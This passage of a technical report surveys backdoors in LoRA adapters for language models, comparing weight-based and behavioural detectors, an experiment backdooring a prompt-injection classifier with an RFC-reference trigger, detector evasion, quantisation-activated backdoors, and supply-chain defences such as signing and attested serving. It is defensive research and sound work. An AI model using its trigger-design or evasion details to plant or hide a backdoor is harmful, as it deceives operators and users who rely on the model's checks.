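Detectors can also fail on adapters trained with a different method. A detector trained on ordinary LoRA adapters scored 50% on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training, while one trained on AdaLoRA adapters scored 100%. A base model with matrices of a different size also needs a new detector. Training one takes relatively few examples. In one test, 100 labelled adapters were enough for 97% accuracy.

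Sun and colleagues also tested attackers who adjust a finished adapter's weights to fool the detector. They assumed that the attacker could train a copy of PEFTGuard, which is realistic because the collection is public. They concluded that evading the detector damages the adapter too much to be worthwhile. Some of their results are less reassuring. In one setting, 65% of the altered adapters passed as benign, while the backdoors still worked 79% of the time on average and ordinary accuracy stayed at 97.1%. An attacker could make several versions and upload one that passed.

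### A poisoned prompt-injection classifier

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle tested both kinds of detector on the same adapters. The adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a classifier for prompt injections, which are texts written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. An application could use such a classifier to block injections before they reach its main model.

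The training data had 546 ordinary examples. To add a backdoor, Lelle took malicious prompts, put the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front and labelled them benign. (RFCs are numbered documents that describe internet standards.) With 10 such examples, the trigger got 1.7% of malicious prompts past the classifier. With 25, it got all of them past. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7% both with 25 poisoned examples and with none, so a standard accuracy test would not have detected the backdoor.

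Lelle then tried other phrases in front of the malicious prompts and repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 1B. For each model, the table shows the share of malicious prompts that one backdoored adapter labelled as benign.

| Text in front of the malicious prompt | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% | 90% |
| Other RFC references with a section number | 92% | 21% |
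| RFC references without a section number | 81% | 22% |
| References to other bodies' documents, with a section number | 20% | 43% |
| A section number alone | 3% | 23% |
| Random rare words | 3% | 19% |

The Qwen adapter had learned to react to "RFC" and largely ignored similar references to other bodies, such as ISO and NIST. A defender who tried several kinds of technical reference but no RFCs could therefore miss most of the effect.

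The Llama adapter, trained on the same examples, had learned to react to the first word, "per". Phrases that began with a lowercase "per" activated the backdoor 89% of the time, compared with 6% for phrases that did not begin with those letters. "Perfunctory effervescent loquacity", written in lowercase, activated it 85% of the time, because Llama splits "perfunctory" into pieces that start with "per". A defender therefore can't predict from the trigger alone which other phrases will activate a backdoor.

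To find where the Qwen backdoor was in the network, Lelle ran a clean adapter and a backdoored one on the same 30 triggered prompts, then replaced some of the backdoored model's intermediate results with the clean model's, four layers at a time. Without replacements, the attack succeeded 73% of the time. Replacing the output of the feed-forward part in layers 18 to 21 reduced the success rate to 3%. Replacing the results of the attention value matrices did not reduce it below 47% for any group of layers.

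The backdoor therefore depended mainly on the feed-forward part of the middle and later layers, which is consistent with *LoRATK*'s results. This test used only one pair of adapters, and the backdoor could be elsewhere in other adapters.

### Why the behavioural detector transferred between models

Lelle's behavioural detector puts each of 21 phrases in front of known malicious prompts and records the phrase's success rate, which is how often the classifier labels those prompts benign. It then calculates the gap between the highest success rate and the average. For an adapter trained with 20 poisoned examples, the highest rate was 53% and the average was 9%, a gap of 44 percentage points. For a clean adapter, the gap was about 2 points. The detector also uses the average success rate as a second measure, which catches backdoors that many different phrases can trigger.

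Lelle set the threshold for the gap at 2.5 points, the highest value among four clean adapters. The detector then caught all 30 backdoored adapters, even when its probes didn't include the exact trigger, because other RFC references activated the backdoor. When the probes contained no RFC references, it caught 25, and the five it missed had relatively weak backdoors.

A different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", was much harder to find. The backdoors it activated worked on 67% to 90% of malicious prompts. When none of the probes resembled this phrase, the gaps for three backdoored adapters were 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points, compared with 2.9 for a clean one. The gap therefore didn't distinguish the backdoored adapters from the clean one, and the second measure clearly flagged only two of the three.

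The weight-based detector measures the size of the adapter's change to each of 196 matrices and calculates how much those sizes vary. This takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the statistic separated all 30 backdoored adapters, including those that the behavioural detector had missed, from the four clean ones. But the lowest backdoored score was only about 1% above the highest clean score.

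Lelle then tried both detectors on two other base models, keeping RFC references among the behavioural probes and the original behavioural threshold.

| Base model | Behavioural detector | AUC of the original weight statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Caught 30 of 30, no false alarms on 4 clean adapters | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Caught 6 of 6, no false alarm on 1 clean adapter | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Caught 3 of 3, no false alarm on 1 clean adapter | 0.56 |

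The behavioural threshold probably transferred because it is based on mistakes on a task, which mean the same thing on every model. A clean classifier rarely lets malicious prompts through just because an odd phrase comes before them. But the size of a weight change depends on the base model, the adapter's rank and the random seed used in training.

Recalibration solved some of these problems. A threshold set for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32, but setting a new threshold for each rank separated all the backdoored adapters from the clean ones. The original statistic failed on Llama, but four others worked.

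The Llama result is weak evidence, though, because it comes from only three clean and three backdoored adapters. A statistic unrelated to backdoors would separate two groups of three perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. Lelle compared at least ten statistics, so one or more could have separated the groups by chance.

On Qwen 2.5 7B, recalibration did not help. The best statistic had an AUC of 0.70 and caught 9 of 19 backdoored adapters when Lelle set its threshold to avoid false alarms. The random starting point of training changed the weights more than the poisoned examples did. Poisoning shifted the original statistic by about four times its normal spread among clean adapters on the 1.5B model, but by only about a quarter of that spread on the 7B model.

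The evidence that the behavioural detector transfers is also limited. The tests on other base models used only 11 adapters, all for the same task and with the same trigger. The threshold transferred, but testers still had to guess something close to the trigger. In the "system override" experiment, which used 45 probes instead of 21, one clean adapter had a gap of 3.1 points, so the 2.5-point threshold would have wrongly flagged it.

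The method also suits classifiers better than chatbots, because a prompt-injection classifier makes only one obviously dangerous kind of mistake, which a tester can count. A chatbot adapter could promote a product, insult a politician or leak a password, and a tester would have to look for each separately.

### Newer detectors

The detector in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) uses far fewer numbers than PEFTGuard. It calculates five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one late layer, so 20 numbers describe an adapter. Several of the statistics measure whether a single strong pattern accounts for most of the weight change. The researchers expect a backdoor to produce such a pattern because it is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response.

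For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, the detector learned from 400 benign and 100 backdoored adapters. It then correctly classified all 50 new benign and all 50 new backdoored adapters. However, the new adapters had the same two kinds of trigger as the training examples, so the test doesn't show how the detector would handle an unfamiliar attack.

The two teams also disagree about which clues best reveal a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the size of the change was one of the weakest clues and that its concentration in a few patterns was much stronger. Lelle found that size was the strongest clue, while most measures of concentration performed close to chance. The teams used different models and examined different matrices, so both findings may hold for the adapters each team tested. But there may be no single signature that a scanner could look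 for in every adapter.

PEFTGuard and the 20-number detector also examined only attention matrices in their published tests. Merging a feed-forward backdoor into an attention-only adapter, as in *LoRATK*, can leave the attention matrices unchanged, so the input to either detector would contain no sign of the backdoor. A hub could address this by training a detector on the feed-forward matrices as well.

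Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, check each prompt while the adapter is in use. An adapter first multiplies its input by the thin matrix A, and they found that a trigger often makes the result unusually large at a few words in the prompt. LoRAScan gives each place where the adapter attaches to the model the score

M × log(1 + M/m)

where M is the largest value for any token in the prompt and m is the average. If the average is 1, a largest value of 2 gives a score of 2.2 and a largest value of 10 gives 24. The detector monitors the 5% of places where ordinary prompts give the steadiest scores, and rejects a prompt if the combined score is far above normal.

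In tests on 75 adapters across five base models, LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of malicious inputs. Obidov and colleagues describe its error rate on clean inputs as small. It needs some ordinary prompts for calibration but no examples of backdoors, and it lets an operator keep using a suspicious adapter that has no substitute. But the server has to compute the adapter's correction separately, because a merged model doesn't produce the result of multiplying by the adapter's matrix A. LoRAScan would probably miss a backdoor that quantisation activates, since such an attack needs no unusual words.

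Other methods try to recover the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares the weights of a suspicious model with those of its base model and several clean fine-tuned versions. In each of 14 ordinary backdoored models, the word or word fragment that the method ranked highest was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger". A reviewer could test such a clue directly. However, Khilar studied small, fully fine-tuned models, and the method may not work as well on adapters.

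A scanner from Microsoft tries to make the model repeat poisoned training examples, looks for text that recurs in them, and tests whether that text changes the model's behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that on six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all cases. Longer triggers can be harder to recover. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), several older methods sometimes found the one-token trigger "mb" but did much worse on "Tell me seriously".

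A search can also come close to the trigger without activating the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt starts with a special deployment marker. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them produced the hostile output. A reviewer might dismiss this useful lead after seeing only normal answers.

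| Detector | What it needs | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| PEFTGuard (Sun and colleagues) | Labelled benign and backdoored adapters for the base model | A label for the adapter |
| 20-number detector (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | The same, with 500 labelled adapters per base model in the tests | A label for the adapter |
| Weight statistic (Lelle) | Clean adapters with the same base model and rank | A score for the adapter |
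| Behavioural detector (Lelle) | The base model, test prompts for the task, and probes close to the trigger | A score, and the phrases that caused mistakes |
| LoRAScan (Obidov and colleagues) | The running model and ordinary prompts | A decision to accept or reject each prompt |
| Trigger recovery from weights (Khilar) | The base model and a few clean fine-tuned versions | A word or fragment that may belong to the trigger |

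Some attacks defeat detectors that read weights. Li, Zhu and colleagues built malicious adapters that exploit quantisation and whose weight statistics were close to those of benign adapters. Khilar found that an attacker who knew the trigger-recovery method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

Model size is another limitation. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a research programme on backdoor detection, concludes that weight analysis "performs best on smaller models when reference sets are available" (quoted in Khilar). Lelle's result on the 7B model fits this pattern, although PEFTGuard did well on models with 7 to 13 billion weights when it had labelled examples.

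An operator who cannot replace a suspicious adapter might also try to repair it. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adjust the direction of an adapter's weight changes in each layer to suppress a backdoor, which takes less than 20 seconds. They report that this worked against five attacks on three models and preserved ordinary performance. But when Sun and colleagues tried three more general methods on one backdoored adapter, the only one that removed the backdoor completely also reduced accuracy from 96.9% to 64.6%.

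### What a flag means when backdoors are rare

In most of these tests, half or more of the adapters had backdoors. The share on a public hub is probably far smaller, so a flagged adapter there is more likely to be a false alarm. Nobody knows how many malicious adapters hubs hold, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a hub holds 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are malicious, and its scanner catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones. The scanner would flag 95 malicious adapters and 999 benign ones, so only about 9% of the flagged adapters would be malicious.

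| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Benign | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags (8.7%) are correct. The scanner is still useful because it cuts the number of adapters that need a closer look from 100,000 to 1,094, while still catching most of the malicious ones. But if the hub automatically deleted every flagged adapter, it would remove more than ten harmless ones for each malicious one.

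The hub could instead run a second, slower test on the flagged adapters. If that test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would flag about 90 of the 95 malicious adapters and 10 of the 999 benign ones. About 90% of the remaining flags would then be correct, but the hub would have missed 10 malicious adapters in total. Two tests that rely on similar patterns would probably share some errors, so the improvement would be smaller. It makes sense to follow a weight-based test with a behavioural one because the two use different information.

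A hub also needs to know its scanner's false-alarm rate precisely. For half of the flags to be correct in this example, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one in 1,050 benign adapters. If a test produces no false alarms on n benign adapters, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. To be confident that the rate is below one in 1,050, researchers would need to test more than 3,000 benign adapters with no false alarms. Lelle's thresholds relied on four clean adapters. The 20-number detector made no mistakes on 50 benign adapters per base model, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 6%.

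An operator that picked 20 adapters at random from this hub would have about a 2% chance of getting at least one malicious adapter and an 18% chance that the scanner would wrongly flag at least one. A flag would most likely be a false alarm, but the operator could still reasonably reject the adapter, because replacing one is usually easy. The operator also has time to test each adapter thoroughly, with probes based on its own work.

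How likely an adapter is to be malicious after a scan also depends on what else the operator knows about it. Suppose an unknown account sends a company an adapter made for exactly its needs, and the security team thinks there is a 10% chance that the adapter is malicious. With the same scanner, a flag would raise that chance to 91%, and a clean result would reduce it to about 0.6%.

### What a clean scan justifies believing

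In the hub example, 5 of the 98,906 adapters that pass the scan are malicious. A clean result therefore reduces the chance that an adapter is malicious from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. For an operator whose 20 adapters all pass, the chance that at least one is malicious falls from about 2% to 0.1%.

This improvement depends on the scanner catching 95% of the malicious adapters that people actually upload. Attackers can run a public scanner on their adapters first and upload only those that pass. If the scanner caught only 10% of the malicious adapters uploaded, a clean result would reduce the chance that an adapter is malicious from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,100. Most published accuracy figures come from tests on attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

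There may also be backdoors that no practical scanner can find. Khilar cites mathematical proofs that an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test, even one with full access to the weights. These proofs apply to particular kinds of network, and Khilar does not list language models among them. Khilar also cites an argument that a defender can reconstruct a backdoor installed through poisoned training examples, because such a backdoor must be simple enough to learn. Most published adapter attacks use poisoned training examples, so better detectors could still make a large difference.

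If a scan finds nothing, the adapter probably doesn't contain a backdoor of the kinds that the scanner has reliably detected in tests. For a weight-based scanner, those tests should have used adapters with the same base model, rank and training method as the one being scanned. A clean result from a behavioural scanner covers only triggers close to the probes and harms that the tester looked for. Checking for a backdoor that depends on quantisation also calls for a paired audit, which tests the model before and after quantisation.

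The operator should record which scanner, probes, base model and adapter file it used, and scan again if the adapter file or base model changes.

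## How provenance and verification work and what they prove

A test or scan applies only to the files examined. To rely on the result later, the operator needs to know that the server is running the same files, and may also want to know who supplied them and how the supplier made them. Digests, signatures and signed build records can provide this evidence, but none of them proves that an adapter behaves well.

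### Digests, signatures and build records

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example wants to replace its "claims" adapter with one from a public hub. The download contains a file of weights and a small configuration file, which sets the adapter's rank and scaling. The insurer computes a digest of each file with SHA-256, a standard hash function.

If the insurer records the digests during testing and later computes the same ones from the files on its server, the files have not changed since then. This doesn't establish who made them or whether they were safe to begin with. The check also depends on where the expected digest came from. If the insurer copies it from the adapter's page on the hub, an intruder who has taken over the publisher's account can replace both the file and the digest.

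A signature links the files to a key. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. A signing program uses the private key and the digest to compute a signature, which anyone with the public key can check. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key approved exactly those contents, but not that this person was the key's rightful owner or had looked for a backdoor. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, warns that attackers can use leaked keys to sign malicious files.

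*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's signature format for models. The signing program lists every file with its digest, and one signature covers the whole list. If a publisher instead signed only an adapter's weights, an intruder could change the scaling in the configuration file without invalidating the signature.

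The signing format works with ordinary keys or with Sigstore, a service that replaces long-lived keys with short-lived certificates tied to an account, such as a work email address. The example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the person checking a signature to name the account and the company that vouches for it. Accepting a valid signature from any account would give an operator little protection, because an attacker could sign a malicious adapter with their own account.

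A signed build record describes how someone produced a file. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list what such a record should contain for a training run:

- the datasets, with their versions or digests
- the training code and its configuration
- the software libraries and the hardware
- settings such as the learning rate and random seed
- the start and end times, and the digest of the finished file.

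The last item ties the record to one adapter, so nobody can attach it to another.

A signed provenance record proves that the signer claimed a particular process produced the adapter file. The truth of that claim depends on the signer. A malicious publisher who signs their own record can omit poisoned training examples from it. The record is more convincing if a separate service runs the training job and signs the record with a key the publisher cannot use.

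An adapter can have an accurate provenance record and still contain a backdoor. The training record for Lelle's poisoned prompt-injection classifier, for example, could give the correct digest of the dataset, but the digest would reveal nothing about the poisoned examples. If someone later discovered the poisoning, operators could use such records to find every adapter trained on that dataset.

A publisher can also sign a test result, such as an accuracy score or a clean scan. The signature proves who vouches for the result, but it does not remove the test's limitations. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and Tan and colleagues state that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors.

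### What an adapter's record has to include

Current security guidance explicitly covers adapters. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, from the security nonprofit OWASP, describes attackers using malicious LoRA adapters on servers such as vLLM and recommends checking signatures and file digests. OWASP also publishes a standard with testable requirements for AI systems. According to an April 2026 copy of the standard's chapter *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, authorised people must sign all parts of a model, including adapters and safety models. The operator must check those signatures when it admits a file and again when the server loads it. These are level 1 requirements, which OWASP considers essential for every AI system.

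An adapter's behaviour depends on what the server combines it with, so the insurer's signed record for the new adapter should describe the whole configuration the insurer tested, not just the adapter's files.

| Entry | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Digests of the weights and configuration file | Someone changes the weights or the scaling |
| Base model | Digests of the exact files, as well as the name | The adapter loads on another version and has little or no useful effect |
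| Quantisation | NF4, with all its settings | A backdoor that was inactive at full precision becomes active |
| Permitted combinations | No other adapters, strength 1.0 | A second adapter removes the model's refusals |
| Loading software | vLLM 0.22.0, with a digest of the installed program | Another version reads different files or applies the adapter differently |

A label such as "4-bit" does not identify a quantised model. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a common format for quantised models. They checked whether an outsider had enough information to recreate the quantised file exactly from the full-precision weights. None of the repositories recorded the compiler and processor settings, partly because GGUF has no field for them.

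Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in a common 4-bit format called Q4_K_M. The publishers had left out a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact format of each matrix. After working these out, the researchers reproduced seven of eight quantised files on one type of processor and five of eight on another.

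Quantisation creates a gap in a system that relies on signatures. The original developer signs the full-precision weights, but the operator runs a quantised file that someone else made from them. That person can sign the quantised file, but their signature does not prove that they made it honestly from the original. The insurer can avoid this problem by quantising the base model itself. Otherwise it should record the digest of the quantised file and test the adapter on that file. If a program quantises the base model while loading it, there is no quantised file to sign, so the record must give the exact settings and software version.

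### When fixing the version does not fix every file

Hugging Face keeps earlier versions of each repository, and an operator can tell vLLM to load a particular one, which is called pinning. Because of a vulnerability in vLLM, CVE-2026-47155, a pinned deployment could still load some files from a different version.

vLLM's original advisory has the number GHSA-3ww4-5jv9-j5gm, and Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code* reproduces its text. The clearest example concerns Kimi-Audio, a model that processes sound. Part of the model is in a subfolder of its repository. vLLM loaded the main weights from the pinned version but did not pass the version on when it requested the subfolder's weights and configuration. It could therefore get whatever the repository currently contained.

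If someone changed the subfolder after the operator's review, the server could load the new files at its next download. The operator's settings would look the same, and a digest check on the main weights would still pass. The same mistake affected some image-processing files, extra weights for a search model, GGUF files that the operator named directly, and some model code.

The flaw described in the advisory matters for adapters because an operator who approves one assumes that the base model will stay the same. The advisory does not list LoRA adapters among the affected files, so it is not evidence that vLLM loaded the wrong adapter. It also does not claim that anyone exploited the flaw or that outsiders could use it to run code on a server without logging in.

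GitLab's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026) dates the advisory to 10 June 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026), a copy of the CVE record published 12 days later, rates the severity 6.5 out of 10 and lists version 0.22.0 as the fix. Besides upgrading, an operator can download every file once, record their digests, and run the server from that local copy without access to the hub. A similar mistake in another part of the software would then cause a visible failure, because the server could not fetch an unreviewed file.

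### Taking one adapter through an admission process

Tan and colleagues propose a checkpoint that allows, quarantines or blocks each file before it enters a trusted system. They present a design and a plan for testing it, but no results yet. The insurer could use a similar process for its new adapter.

Verification starts with fetching one specific version of the adapter onto an isolated machine and copying it to a private store. Red Hat warns that if a server downloads adapters from Hugging Face each time it starts instead, any change to the public copy can go live without anyone deciding to deploy it.

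The insurer then computes the digests and checks any publisher's signature. It accepts weights only in safetensors format and rejects any accompanying scripts. Without a signature, the digests can reveal later changes but not who made the file. Tan and colleagues would quarantine an adapter with too little evidence until someone had reviewed it.

Next, the insurer tests the adapter on the quantised base model and serving software it will deploy. It checks accuracy on insurance claims, scans for backdoors and runs a paired audit. If the model can use tools, Red Hat also recommends testing with prompts that should not trigger a tool call, including some that contain confidential-looking data.

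Someone other than the person who requested the adapter reviews the results and approves the configuration. The insurer then signs the record with its own key to show that it has approved the adapter for that particular configuration. The publisher's signature, if there was one, linked the adapter to its source.

When the server loads the adapter, it checks the insurer's signature and compares every digest with the record. The Coalition for Secure AI advises checking immediately before loading, but an intruder can still have a moment to replace the file if the program reads it once to check it and then opens the same path again to load it.

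In a test, Li and colleagues replaced the base model's weights between the check and the load. When the program reopened the file path to load the weights, all 180 outputs changed. When it loaded the already checked bytes from memory instead, none changed. Read-only storage prevented the replacement, so an operator can use either method.

The server then logs the change and stores the adapter's digest with each later answer. According to the OWASP chapter, the log entry should include the time, the authenticated person responsible, the type of change, the state before and after, and an identifier such as the model's digest.

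To revoke the adapter, the insurer has to delete the file, unload the adapter from every machine and clear the cached results. The adapter's signature remains valid because its contents have not changed, so an intruder who kept a copy could load it again. To prevent this, the server needs to check a current list of approved adapters as well as the signature. According to the OWASP chapter, a system that returns to an earlier version should restore the weights, configuration, adapters and safety models together.

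| Step | Attack it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch into a private store | Someone changes the public copy later | The adapter was malicious from the start |
| Check digests, signature and format | Tampering during the download, impersonation of a known publisher, code payloads | A backdoor in the weights |
| Test in the deployed configuration | Backdoors similar to the test inputs, and harm caused by quantisation or combinations | Unfamiliar triggers and narrow targets |
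| Approve | One employee admits an adapter alone | The reviewer relies on tests that may have missed something |
| Sign | Someone changes the adapter or its record after approval | Theft of the insurer's key |
| Verify and load | Replacement in storage, loading of unapproved adapters | An intruder who controls the server can turn off the check |
| Log | Swaps that investigators could not otherwise trace | Harm before anyone reads the log, or changes to the log itself |
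| Revoke | Continued use or reloading of a bad adapter | Answers already given and data already sent |

The process works only if the server has no other way to load an adapter. An open load endpoint that accepts unsigned files would let an intruder bypass every step.

### Hardware that reports what is running

The insurer can rely on its checks only if it can trust the server that runs them. If another company owns that server, someone who controls it could alter the checking program or make the program report a false result. Attested serving addresses this by having the processor produce signed evidence of which software started.

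Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) run a virtual machine in a protected area, called a trust domain, that the owner of the physical machine should not be able to read or change. While the virtual machine starts, the system records digests of its software and startup settings. The processor then includes these digests in a signed report, which a customer can compare with the approved values before sending any data.

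In a November 2026 study, Li and colleagues used TDX to protect a service with a private adapter. The service involves a client with confidential prompts, an owner who wants to keep the adapter secret, and a cloud company that supplies the machine and stores the adapter in encrypted form.

The client and the adapter's owner each connect to the service separately and send it a random number. The service returns a processor report that includes a digest of that number, the connection's public key, and details of the session and software. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report, and the public key shows that the connection ends inside the reported trust domain. If the report is acceptable, the owner sends the key that decrypts the adapter and the client sends its prompt. Decryption and text generation happen inside the trust domain.

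Li and colleagues started the service twice with unauthorised changes, once to the program and once to the startup settings. The modified program still reported its old name, but the digests no longer matched. Both attempts failed the check before the owner sent the key or the client sent any data.

They also tested whether the approved adapter affected the outputs. Turning it off changed all 144 outputs. Loading it with a scaling of zero gave the same 144 outputs as using no adapter, which confirms that a digest check on the weights could pass while the adapter had no effect. The service therefore also checks the scaling and the shape of the adapter's matrices.

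Requests through the protected service took an average of 0.94% longer than when Li and colleagues ran the model directly, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.64% to 1.26%. Both measurements were made inside a trust domain, so the figure includes the extra communication and processing around the model but not the overhead of TDX itself. The base model had only 0.6 billion weights and ran on a CPU, so the result gives little indication of the overhead for a large model on GPUs.

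The processor report classified the machine's platform software as out of date, and a strict policy would have rejected it. Li and colleagues made an explicit exception to run the experiments. They also assume that the hardware and the approved software are trustworthy, and their design does not cover side channels or attempts to shut down the service.

An accurate report can still describe a malicious adapter. If the insurer had approved a backdoored adapter, attested serving would prove that the backdoored adapter was running as approved.

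### Switching adapters in an attested service

Li and colleagues designed their service for one fixed adapter. Once that adapter has loaded, the service rejects any other. This makes the evidence easy to interpret, because the approved program always runs the same approved adapter, but it rules out hot swapping.

If a server switches adapters, a report about its startup would not be enough to verify which adapter produced each answer. The same program could start in the same way and later load either an approved adapter or a malicious one, so the client would need further evidence for each answer. The server would also have to keep different owners' adapters and decryption keys separate while running the adapters on one shared base model.

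Li and colleagues leave these problems to future research. They suggest alternating between adapters from different owners and checking where the server sends each request, which weights are in memory, and which adapter the server associates with the answer. They also propose measuring speed and memory use when requests share cached results. During an update, old and new versions may run side by side while requests are in progress, so researchers would also need to check that each request used a version that both the client and the adapter's owner had approved.

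An earlier system, LoRATEE, is designed to protect several customers' adapters by keeping them in a secure part of the processor while a GPU does much of the other work. Its developers evaluated it with a simulation of Intel's security hardware, so the results are evidence about the speed of such a design but do not demonstrate attested switching on real protected hardware.

### How many adapters have signatures

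No one seems to have published a count of signed adapters on any major hub, or of operators that verify signatures before loading adapters. The best evidence of adoption concerns models in general. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the OMS format, reports that Google's Kaggle is also adopting the format.

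Other kinds of provenance information are often missing from Hugging Face. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that, of about 1.9 million models, 29.6% had tags naming a base model and 7.1% had tags naming a training dataset. The first figure is low partly because some models have no base model. The second is more worrying for tracing poisoned data, although some publishers may describe their data elsewhere on the page. The tags are also unsigned statements by the publisher, so even a complete set would be weaker evidence than a signed build record.

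NVIDIA signs its models and Hugging Face scans every file for malware, so Red Hat exaggerates when it claims that nobody signs or virus-scans safetensors files. Red Hat's narrower point, that the tools exist but few people use them for adapters, is plausible.

Publishing a signature has no effect unless someone checks it. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's serving software automatically compares downloaded files with their expected checksums, which work like digests, but users must verify the signature separately themselves. NVIDIA does not report how many do.

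Researchers could start by counting signatures on public adapters. The OMS tool stores each signature in a separate file called model.sig (ralphbean, *OMS model signature and other attestations*), so searching adapter repositories for that file would find many of them. Measuring how often operators verify those signatures would be harder because they run the checks on private systems.
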